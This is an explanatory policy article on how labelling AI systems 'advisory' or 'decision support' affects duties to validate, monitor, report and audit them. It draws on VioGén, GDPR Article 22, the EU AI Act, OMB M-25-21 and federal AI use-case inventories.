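# Calling AI outputs "advisory" and the duty to evaluate them

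## What does it mean to call an AI system advisory?

An advisory system is software whose output goes to a person who is formally free to accept or reject it. Some hospitals use advisory systems to warn of sepsis, some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and programmers use them to draft code. Vendors and public bodies usually call them "decision support". The name matters because several laws require a developer to prove a system's accuracy if it makes the decision, but require much less proof, or none, if it only informs the person who decides.

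Spain's police have used an advisory system called VioGén since 2007. The Interior Ministry runs it, and it estimates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer violence again. An officer asks her a fixed list of questions, such as whether a weapon was used or whether there were economic problems, and enters the answers. The software combines them using preset weights and returns a risk level. The officer then picks protective measures from the set for that level. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, a woman at the lowest level gets an occasional discreet check, while one at the highest may get an alarm button or a guard at her house. Prosecutors and judges also receive the risk level. The system held more than 100,000 active cases in September 2026, according to Baena's *En España hay 111.166 casos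 activos y supervisados* (2026).

VioGén's risk score is not binding. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, classes VioGén as a recommendation system because it triggers no measure by itself. Police training covers when to depart from its recommendation, which is called an override. Overrides are rare, since officers keep the score about 95% of the time. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) recounts the case of Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid whom the software rated at low risk in 2022. The police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

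A New York Times investigation, which The Star carried as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), gives figures on how often the score is wrong. About 8% of women with a "negligible" rating and 14% of those with a "low" rating reported further harm. Partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had negligible or low ratings.

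The 95% does not show on its own that officers rubber-stamp the score, because a careful officer would agree about that often with a score that was right 95 times in 100. The 55 deaths out of 98 have to be compared with the share of all women who were rated at little risk. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) puts that share at about 85% of active cases in late 2024. If it was the same in earlier years (it may not have been), low-rated women made up 85% of the caseload and 56% of the deaths, and women with higher ratings would have been in more than four times as much danger. So the score probably carries real information, but more than half of the reviewed deaths were still among the women who got the least protection. These figures don't show whether officers working without the software would have missed fewer of them.

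### Four evaluation duties

An evaluation duty is an obligation to find out how often a system is wrong, before or during use, and to act on the result. Four such duties matter here, and an institution can meet one while neglecting the rest.

Validation means testing a system against known outcomes, ideally in the population where it will be used. For VioGén, that would mean running the questionnaire on old cases and comparing the scores with what happened. The test has to cover the finished score, not just each question's statistical link with repeat violence. It also has to cover the cut-off between "low" and "medium", because that determines who gets a patrol.

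Accuracy tracking is the continuing measurement of errors once a system is in use. The ministry evidently does some of this, since the 8% and 14% figures are its own. It also revises the system. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reported in December 2026 that the ministry was preparing a new risk protocol after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders. The new indicators include digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad* (2026). Even a good test of the 2007 questionnaire would have shown little about how well it handles harassment by phone nearly two decades later.

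The third duty is to report serious errors to an authority or to the public. Sánchez (2026) reported in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* that in November 2026 Spain's Transparency Council gave the ministry ten days to hand over the records of technical incidents for both versions of VioGén. The ministry was ordered to disclose these records rather than volunteering them, and a technical incident may be an outage that didn't affect anyone's risk score.

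Independent audit, an examination by someone with no stake in the answer, comes last. Eticas Foundation's *The External Audit of the VioGen System* relied on reverse engineering, which means inferring from the outside how the software works. The foundation could not establish the exact formula or the weights, and according to Sanz Gallardo it found that VioGén had never undergone an independent external technical audit. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Madrid's regional government called for an urgent review of the algorithms because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating. An auditor with access to the case files could determine whether that share is far too low or about right.

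### How much of the decision the machine makes

Engineers have long graded how people and computers divide a task. The best-known scale dates from 1978 and is by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) lists the ten levels of a later version. The right-hand column below adds what happens at each level if the person does nothing.

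| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Recommends one option | No action |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out on approval | No action |
| 6 | Carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it in time | The recommendation takes effect |
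| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | The action stands |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | The action stands |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it selects to | The action stands |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the person | The action stands |

"Advisory" covers a wide range of systems, from level 2 to level 6, because a person can still say no at each level. If a tired reviewer ignores the system, the advice goes unused at level 4, but the machine's decision takes effect at level 6. Ziadeh and Knoche found that many of the AI aids in their survey did the whole analysis and left users only to agree or disagree, which puts those aids at level 4 or 5.

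*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that the scale, by running in a single line from human control to computer control, hides designs with high levels of both. A later refinement of the scale splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and a system can have a different level of automation at each. VioGén automates the analysis almost completely, because the officer does not weigh the answers, but it leaves the choice of action formally open. People who call it advisory are referring to that choice, while those who call it automated usually mean the analysis.

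In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify human-in-the-loop setups using computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. They model the system as a program that can pause to ask a person questions. A question counts as real only if the answer can change what the program may go on to produce. In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real questions, so the person can stop it but cannot alter its output. In an endpoint action, it asks one real question at the end, and the answer becomes the result. In an involved interaction, there is no fixed limit on the number of real questions. For example, a driver who can only accept or reject a single route from a route planner is doing trivial monitoring, one who picks from several routes performs an endpoint action, and one who works through destination, timing and stops with the planner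 has an involved interaction. All three planners would pass as advisory, but on this analysis a user who can only accept or reject an output has about as much influence as one with an emergency stop button.

### The argument for exemption

There is a serious case for leaving advisory systems outside the evaluation duties. Nobody demands a clinical trial of a medical textbook or an error rate for a colleague's informal opinion, even though both are sometimes wrong. The doctor who consults them has examined the patient, knows things the book does not contain, and is responsible for the result. A software recommendation is one more input to the doctor's decision, and a competent doctor notices and discards a wrong one. If the doctor fails to notice, the bad decision can already be judged through malpractice suits, appeals, and professional discipline. Testing the software by itself would measure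 the wrong thing, since a good doctor can make good decisions with a mediocre tool. The cost of testing might also keep a useful tool from reaching anyone.

There is some evidence that human review reduces errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that 93% of its accusations proved wrong when no person took part, against 44% when a person reviewed them. The two sets of cases may have differed, so human review may not account for all of this large gap. An error rate of 44% is also very high for a process that includes a safeguard.

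The argument holds only if the person who checks has time to look at the case as well as the score, facts that the software lacks, and some idea of how reliable the software is. An officer who reads "low risk" cannot give it the right weight without knowing how many women with that rating come to harm, and finding that out requires an evaluation.

The person also needs skill, and how much depends on the job. Chiodo and colleagues point out that someone who must correct a bad output has to be as capable as the machine at the original task, whereas someone who may simply abort the task only has to recognise that something is wrong. The person needs authority as well. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* that operators may hold back from an override for fear of the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. Finally,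 the person must be willing to disagree with the system. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, test this willingness.

Crootof and colleagues, who ask when a person can be blamed, arrive at nearly the same list. They say a person may fairly bear responsibility for the final decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. These conditions depend on the workplace and can hold on one hospital ward but not the next, even if both use the same software. A vendor therefore cannot ensure they are met by labeling the product "decision support."

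### What the person is there to do

The argument also assumes that the person is there to catch mistakes. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an algorithmic process, and correction is only one of them. A reviewer in that role may spot an obvious error, counter a known bias, or adjust generally sound advice to an unusual case. For example, an estimate of surgical risk may assume that the patient can receive a blood transfusion, but a patient who is a Jehovah's Witness may refuse one. The backup role is similar, as when a pilot takes over after the autopilot fails.

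Much of the rest of the list has little to do with accuracy. A person can give a prisoner reasons for a sentence, or spare someone the indignity of being judged by a machine. People can also slow a process down on purpose, keep a job that software would otherwise take, or link the system to its users. Crootof and colleagues also describe a stand-in role, in which the person's presence shows that someone has acted on the risks of automation, whether or not it helps. They suspect that many of the people now in automated processes fill this role.

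A person may also be included in the process so that somebody answers for the outcome, which is reasonable if that person could have changed it. The researchers Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang call someone a "liability sponge" if they take on legal and moral responsibility, possibly without real power over the result. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame as the front of a car takes the impact of a crash, which protects the technology and the people who built or bought it. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators later found a design flaw in the automated flight controls, and regulators found that Boeing had misled them about it. An institution that can blame an operator has less reason to ask how often the system is wrong.

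### Where the label takes effect

The word "advisory" can remove a duty to evaluate a system when it appears in a statute, a contract, or an office's working practices. In a statute, it does so through the scope test, the wording that determines which systems a rule covers. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes from medical-device regulation much of the software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided those professionals can review the basis for its advice. The team behind Sepsis Watch, Duke University's sepsis alarm, worked closely with regulatory officials to make sure it qualified for the exclusion. Crootof and colleagues note that the exclusion depends on the developer's intention that a professional will review the output, and can apply even if the process does not actually depend on one.

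Contracts and terms of use affect who is liable for errors. If a seller tells customers in the terms to verify every output, an undetected error becomes the customer's failure to verify, and the seller has less reason to count errors. By contrast, IDx-DR, a rare product that makes a diagnosis with no doctor involved, is covered by malpractice insurance because no doctor is involved, and an insurer has good reason to ask how often it is wrong.

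A habit of following an advisory tool can form without any legal text. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend migrants for enforcement steps, including preparation for removal. The department told the Information Commissioner's Office that the tool recommends which immigration action to consider next. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) is a complaint, but its account of daily use comes from the department's own training manuals. Caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. A rejection also stays open to change for longer than an acceptance, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. According to the manuals, the reasons are meant to help find faults in the tool's rules and data, which is a sensible purpose.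 But because reasons come only from rejections, they can reveal only faults that a caseworker noticed. If a caseworker accepts a bad recommendation, nothing in the file shows the Home Office that the tool was wrong.

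## How do laws decide whether a system is only advisory?

Whether a law treats a system as only advisory usually depends on how much the software contributes to a decision. Lawmakers have tried several wordings for this, including "solely", "a principal basis", "materially influencing" and "substantially assist or replace". The wording can determine whether anyone has to measure how often the system is wrong.

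A single example makes the tests easier to compare. An employer receives 400 applications for a job. A résumé-ranking tool scores each one against the job description and sorts the list. The recruiter opens the top 30 and invites eight people to interview. The recruiter could open the other 370 but in practice doesn't. The tool doesn't reject anyone itself, and the vendor sells it as decision support.

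### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The article sets no accuracy test, although under a recital (a non-binding explanatory passage), organisations should minimise the risk of errors.

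Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2018, European data protection authorities issued guidance that human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it. A token gesture is not enough. The guidance rejects a literal reading of "solely", which would exempt almost any system in which a person takes the final step.

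The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The court also wanted to close a gap in the woman's protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, she would have to seek an explanation from a lender that did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would owe her nothing under these rules.

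The ruling sets no numerical threshold for "strong" reliance, and an agreement rate like VioGén's 95% cannot establish one by itself. (Police work falls under a separate EU directive, which also uses the word "solely".) In the résumé example, the 370 unread applicants have a decent argument that the score decided their cases, because the recruiter saw nothing else about them, but the argument is much weaker for the 30 whose applications the recruiter read.

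### City and state wording in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". City rules adopted in 2023 narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer who gives the score 40% of the weight, and experience and education 30% each, is covered, but one who weights all three equally is not. Few recruiters write down weights like these. Weights also poorly describe the résumé example, where the score determines which applications anyone reads.

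A covered employer must have an independent bias audit less than a year old, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people, or gives them high scores, across sexes and racial or ethnic groups. The audit doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that ranked applicants at random would tend to pass.

California has two sets of rules with very different thresholds for coverage. The Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making" about one, which the ranking tool plainly does. But the regulations impose little duty to evaluate the tool. Employers must keep its data for four years, and a court hearing a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested for bias.

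The state's privacy regulations, which apply to existing uses from January 2027, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements are close to Crootof and colleagues' list of conditions under which someone can fairly bear responsibility, except that they leave out time. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the privacy agency dropped those words in 2025.

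Colorado's AI Act of 2024 has a wider test. It covers a system that is a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning it assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. The test doesn't require proof that the recruiter relied on the score. The employer would have to assess the tool's impact every year and include in the assessment the metrics used to evaluate its performance. Colorado's legislature has since revisited the law, starting with a 2025 vote to delay it until June 2026, so the 2024 wording is more useful as a model for drafting than as a guide to the state's current rule.

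### "Materially influencing" the outcome

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and assessing someone's risk of becoming a crime victim. A system with a listed use is high-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it because it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The list is exhaustive, so software for an unlisted use is not subject to the high-risk duties under Annex III, however much it influences people.

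Article 6(3) contains four exceptions, and a provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) needs to meet only one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of each:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task. It might sort school applications by the grade applied for, without judging the applicants.
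- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished. It might flag contradictions in a completed document, but the improvement may not change anybody's legal or economic position.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as odd grading by a teacher. It may not replace or influence the finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task. It might find the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim.

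The Commission's draft mostly excludes decision support from the fourth exception, even though the exception appears to fit it. General information for the person who decides can count as preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot, because the Commission considers its role decisive. On this reading, a score for a particular applicant is never merely preparatory, whatever the recruiter does with it.

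A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it fits one of the four exceptions. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. The résumé ranker does this when it predicts how well people would do a job, so its provider can't use any of the exceptions. In one of the draft's examples, software compares new hiring decisions with past ones to find inconsistencies. This might fit the third exception, but the software loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

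### Human review, split systems and disclaimers

In the draft it published on 19 May 2026, the Commission says that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it has no effect on whether the use is on the list. Human involvement can help show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot exempt a product simply by requiring human review. The Commission treats human oversight as one of the obligations that apply to high-risk systems, not as a way to avoid them.

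One of the draft's examples closely resembles the tool described above. The system scores and ranks candidates and produces lists such as a top five, while recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The European Commission classes it as high-risk because the scores are still a primary input to the decision. In another example, a background-check tool labels applicants by risk. The process formally includes human review, but an employer may exclude people with a "high risk" label before anyone opens their files.

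Under the draft, modules whose joint output materially influences a decision about a person count as one system, even if some of them would be exempt alone. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules just by splitting a product into one module that extracts qualifications, another that compares them with the job and a third that sorts the list. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. A component that is separable and doesn't feed into the assessment can stay exempt.

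The draft also limits the effect of a vendor's disclaimer. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's materials, including instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission considers it insufficient to exclude high-risk uses in the terms of service if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. A general-purpose product is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed AI and warns that it may be hard to rebut. Many providers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing.

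This guidance is provisional. The European Commission's web page summarising the draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, listed a consultation open until 23 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow. Even the adopted guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the act.

Classifying by purpose is practical because the provider has to classify the product before selling it, when nobody knows how a given recruiter will behave. A regulator can also check the purpose from the product and its advertising, without watching anyone at work. A reasonable objection is that the tool gets the same classification whether a recruiter reads all 400 applications and uses the ranking only to choose the order, or never looks past the top 30. In the first case, the provider pays for testing even though the tool may have little effect.

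### What an exempt provider still has to do

A provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. Before selling the system, it must write an assessment that states the intended purpose, why the use is on the Annex III list, which exception the provider relies on, and why the system does no profiling. The assessment does not have to include an error rate. The provider must then register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment at any time, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

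The Digital Omnibus, the package of AI Act amendments that the EU passed in July 2026, kept these duties. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration of exempt systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept it as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but reduced the information providers must enter. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* also describes registration as still mandatory, with less information required.

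The cuts removed two items from the registration form: the list of member states where the system is available and a short summary of the grounds for considering it not high-risk. A provider still has to name the exception it relies on, so the public could learn that a provider calls its tool "preparatory" but not why. The reasoning stays in a document that authorities must request to see.

The Omnibus also moved the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private employer could therefore keep using a résumé ranker bought before December 2027 without coming under the duties, as long as the vendor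 does not significantly change its design.

### "A principal basis"

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets stricter duties for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, employment, or health and safety.

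The wording "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one such basis, so a score and an interview could both qualify. OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, presents its definition as the same one but uses "the primary basis", which suggests a single main ground. Under that wording, a tool given the same weight as an interview might fall outside the definition.

OMB accepts that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But under footnote 27 of the memorandum (copy hosted by the civil liberties group ACLU, 2025), AI can be part of a process in one of the high-impact areas and still fall outside the definition if its output isn't actually a principal basis for the decision. So an agency can use AI in a hiring or benefits process and still conclude that the duties don't apply.

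OMB presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, recidivism assessments and pre-employment screening for federal jobs. The introduction to its list is circular because it refers to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in these areas. On a literal reading, an agency must decide whether the AI is a principal basis for the decision before it can apply the presumption. But OMB also requires an official to put in writing any finding that a listed use is not high-impact, which makes more sense if the presumption comes first.

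An agency must test a high-impact system before use, in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and then monitor its performance. It must also assess the system's impact and have that assessment reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. People affected must have access to human review and, when appropriate, an appeal. The agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, although small pilots are exempt and the agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. OMB defines the risks of AI to include cases where the software "merely informs" a decision, but the testing duties apply in those cases only if the output is also a principal basis for the decision.

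The OMB and EU rules also apply only to software that counts as AI. OMB excludes systems that run only on rules written by people, and the AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A questionnaire with preset weights, like VioGén's, could therefore be excluded from both, regardless of how much the officer relies on it.

### The résumé ranker under each test

The answers below assume the facts given at the start, with 30 applications read and 370 unread. The federal row also assumes the employer is a US agency.

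| Test | Key wording | Is the ranker covered? | What follows if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Probably for the 370, after SCHUFA; probably not for the 30 | A lawful ground for the decision; usually human intervention on request and a right to contest; no set accuracy test |
| New York City | "substantially assist or replace" | Yes if the score outweighs every other criterion; arguably yes for the 370 in any case | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates |
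| California employment rules | "facilitates human decision making" | Yes | Four years of records; bias testing can count in a discrimination case |
| California privacy rules | "substantially replaces" human decision-making | Arguably for the 370; no for the 30 if the recruiter's review is real | Notice, access to information, risk assessment, and an opt-out with exceptions for some hiring tools |
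| Colorado (2024 wording) | "substantial factor" | Yes | Yearly impact assessment with performance metrics, notice, appeal |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | "materially influencing the outcome" | Yes, and profiling bars every exception | Accuracy testing and declared accuracy levels, monitoring after sale, reports of serious incidents |
| OMB M-25-21 | "a principal basis" | Presumed yes, unless the agency documents otherwise | Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring, human review |

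Only the AI Act and M-25-21 require anyone to test in advance whether the ranker identifies good candidates. The New York and California employment rules mainly address discrimination, and a tool can do well on that and badly on accuracy, or the reverse. The AI Act comes closest to requiring all four evaluation duties, but the provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity check itself, so there is no independent audit.

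The tests also require different evidence. A lawyer could apply the AI Act or the 2024 Colorado wording after reading the vendor's documents and seeing a demonstration. The New York test, the California privacy rules and M-25-21 depend on what the recruiter does, which varies between offices and can change during a busy week.

### What supplies the justification for a decision

The most detailed attempt to apply the federal test is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo of 27 August 2026 from Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency. Kupor urges agencies to adopt AI throughout hiring, partly to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. He reviews common uses, including résumé screening and candidate ranking, and concludes that AI is typically not a principal basis in any of them.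 For most uses, this conclusion holds only under conditions stated in the memo, and a use that fails its conditions counts as high-impact.

Kupor asks agencies to "identify what in fact supplies the justification for the decision or action". A formal sign-off does not settle this. If an official independently reviews the application and reaches a conclusion it supports, the justification comes from the official's judgment and the record. The AI is then not a principal basis for the decision, and the high-impact duties do not apply. If officials in practice approve the output without reviewing the underlying record, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact.

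Under the separate conditions for ranking, an official must be able to trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own responses, and to confirm that the plan yields that score. The official must also review the whole application package, and must be someone who "would reach the same result" from the source documents. The recruiter in the example left 370 packages unread and so fails these conditions. Meeting them would require reviewing all 400 packages, which would take forty hours at six minutes each. An agency that fully met the conditions would therefore save much less time than one that met them only nominally.

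This is a better question than whether a person was present because it addresses actual reliance on the AI, but an outsider could rarely check the answer. Suppose one official reads an application closely, agrees with the AI's rationale and records reasons that cite the applicant's work history. A second official copies the AI's rationale, which cites the same work history, and changes a few words. Kupor would exempt the first use but not the second, even though the two files could look the same.

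The memo does make some failures visible. An auditor who had both the second official's rationale and the AI's could catch an official whose file never refers to the application or whose rationale repeats the AI's word for word. OPM also plans to address AI in its oversight of agencies' hiring, and its staff could see the files. The public sees much less, because OMB requires agencies to publish only a summary of each determination and its justification, which can describe a careful workflow that nobody follows. A rejected applicant can't use the memo to make an agency show that it followed the workflow either, because Kupor states that the memo creates no enforceable rights.

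An agency could test whether officials would have reached the same results without the AI by giving a sample of applications to a second official who hasn't seen its output, then comparing the two sets of decisions. Frequent disagreement would cast doubt on the claim that they would have. Under Kupor's model form, agencies are to revisit a determination if testing or audits show that the review controls are not working, but the memo does not require this test.

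Tools that screen résumés against minimum qualifications are exempt only if, among other conditions, the agency establishes accuracy "through sampling and quality assurance sufficient to support the official's reliance". Kupor wants agencies to give particular attention to determinations that would remove an applicant. This condition conflicts somewhat with the reason for the exemption, because if the official's own reading of the record justifies the decision, there should be little reliance to support. Requiring accuracy checks implies that officials will rely on the output to some extent, which is realistic.

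The memo gives no sample size, which greatly affects the chance of finding errors. Suppose a tool marks 600 applicants as unqualified and is wrong in 30 cases (5%). If the agency checks 20 of the 600 at random, it has about a 35% chance of finding no errors. If it checks 60, the chance falls to about 4%. Neither check would reveal much if the person doing it could see the tool's answer and was inclined to agree with it.

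The condition also has gaps. It appears in the memo's entry on screening but not in the one on ranking, although a low rank can also end an application. Kupor sets no maximum error rate and does not require agencies to publish what they find. The memo also states that it is not meant to be stricter than M-25-21, which has no sampling rule for systems outside the high-impact category. An agency that skipped the sampling could therefore argue that the condition was advice and not a binding rule.

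## What happens to evaluation once a tool is classed as supportive?

US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of the AI they use. These inventories are the fullest public record of what happens after officials decide that a tool only supports a decision. Each agency states there which of its tools are "high-impact", the label that triggers federal testing duties.

OMB requires agencies to follow seven practices for a high-impact tool. They must test it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who act on its output, provide human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable, offer human review or appeal, and give users and the public a way to give feedback. An agency that can't see a model's code or data still has to test it another way, such as by querying it and checking the outputs.

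If an official overturns OMB's presumption that a use is high-impact, the tool goes into the inventory as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", and all seven practices become optional.

The inventory form uses the same cutoff. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies must answer the questions about testing, monitoring, independent review and appeals only for fully deployed, high-impact tools. For some common uses, including drafting documents and generating code, an agency can just certify that they exist somewhere in the organisation. A blank answer doesn't prove that nobody tested the tool. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Energy Department answered the risk questions for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that it had classed as not high-impact,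 though the guidance didn't require it to.

### Homeland Security's inventory

In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 were presumed high-impact, but DHS determined that they were not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that many of the 46 belonged to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). For most of them, DHS's reason was that the tool had a supportive function.

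One of the 46 is ELITE, which ICE buys from the software company Palantir and has used since June 2025. A language model extracts addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants and puts them into a standard format. Officers use the results as leads. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* classes ELITE as not high-impact on the grounds that the AI's output is only an address, officers "review and validate" it before acting, and enforcement decisions are based on the full investigation.

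A user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media describes ELITE as a "targeting tool" for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets". This description and DHS's could both be accurate, because OMB's rules cover only the functions that rely on AI, not the software around them. If the language model only extracts addresses and conventional software does the rest, DHS has described the AI part correctly.

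The officers' review is the weakest of DHS's three reasons, since OMB says a tool can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The other two are partly persuasive, because an address doesn't establish that anyone should be arrested. But it does help determine where officers go, and a wrong address could send them to a stranger's home. Officers who compare each address with the warrant would presumably catch most of these errors. DHS could use a few hundred documents to measure how often the model gets an address wrong and how often officers notice. The entry includes neither figure, and this classification doesn't require DHS to produce them.

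DHS used this kind of argument before the current rules existed. According to the law and policy site Just Security, the department had classed earlier tools as not "rights-impacting" (the Biden administration's term) because a human reviewed the output.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the inventory DHS posted in July 2026 with the January version. CBP had downgraded its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and erased its earlier risk-management answers. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit policy group, said CBP had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it". The form doesn't require those answers under the new label, so CBP may have just been tidying up the entry. The missing reason is harder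 to excuse, because OMB tells agencies to publish one.

DHS also downgraded its use of a visa database, but explained that the tool is an advanced search function. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" status, which can exempt a tool from the seven practices, although the reader had been in operation since September 2025. The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, raised a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards.

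The high-impact label doesn't guarantee that anyone has evaluated a tool either. ICE agents were already using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that matches faces and fingerprints against government records, when the January inventory came out. The app was labelled high-impact, but ICE had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring protocols, and had no appeal process. But the public could see those gaps. By July, DHS had generally filled in the risk sections for its high-impact tools, while ELITE had no such sections to fill in because of its label.

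### The government-wide count

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the official 2025 inventory at 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which uses OMB's data file, counts another 110 that were presumed high-impact but determined not to be. DHS's 46 probably make up about two-fifths of those 110.

Agencies reported that pre-deployment testing was complete for only 45 of the 445 high-impact uses and in progress for 82. They left the rest blank, but many of those tools were not yet in full use and so needed no answer. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at deployed high-impact tools and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. So the high-impact label often did not lead to a complete record, at least at first.

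Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring high-impact tools into compliance or stop using them. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine risk fields for 90 deployed tools, including aids for reading colonoscopies and breast exams. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any tools that did not comply. An agency could also meet the deadline by reclassifying a tool as not high-impact, and the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency both reclassified tools in April.

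### Are the exempt tools just minor ones?

Some of the reclassified tools clearly are supportive. The Energy Department's included Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency's was a records management system. It is hard to see what a person would appeal in either case. NASA has one high-impact use out of 425, which it says is because most of its AI is still in research.

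The best evidence against wholesale evasion comes from Brookings, which matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of the uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Eight others gained one. If agencies were relabelling whatever they could, far fewer uses would have kept the label.

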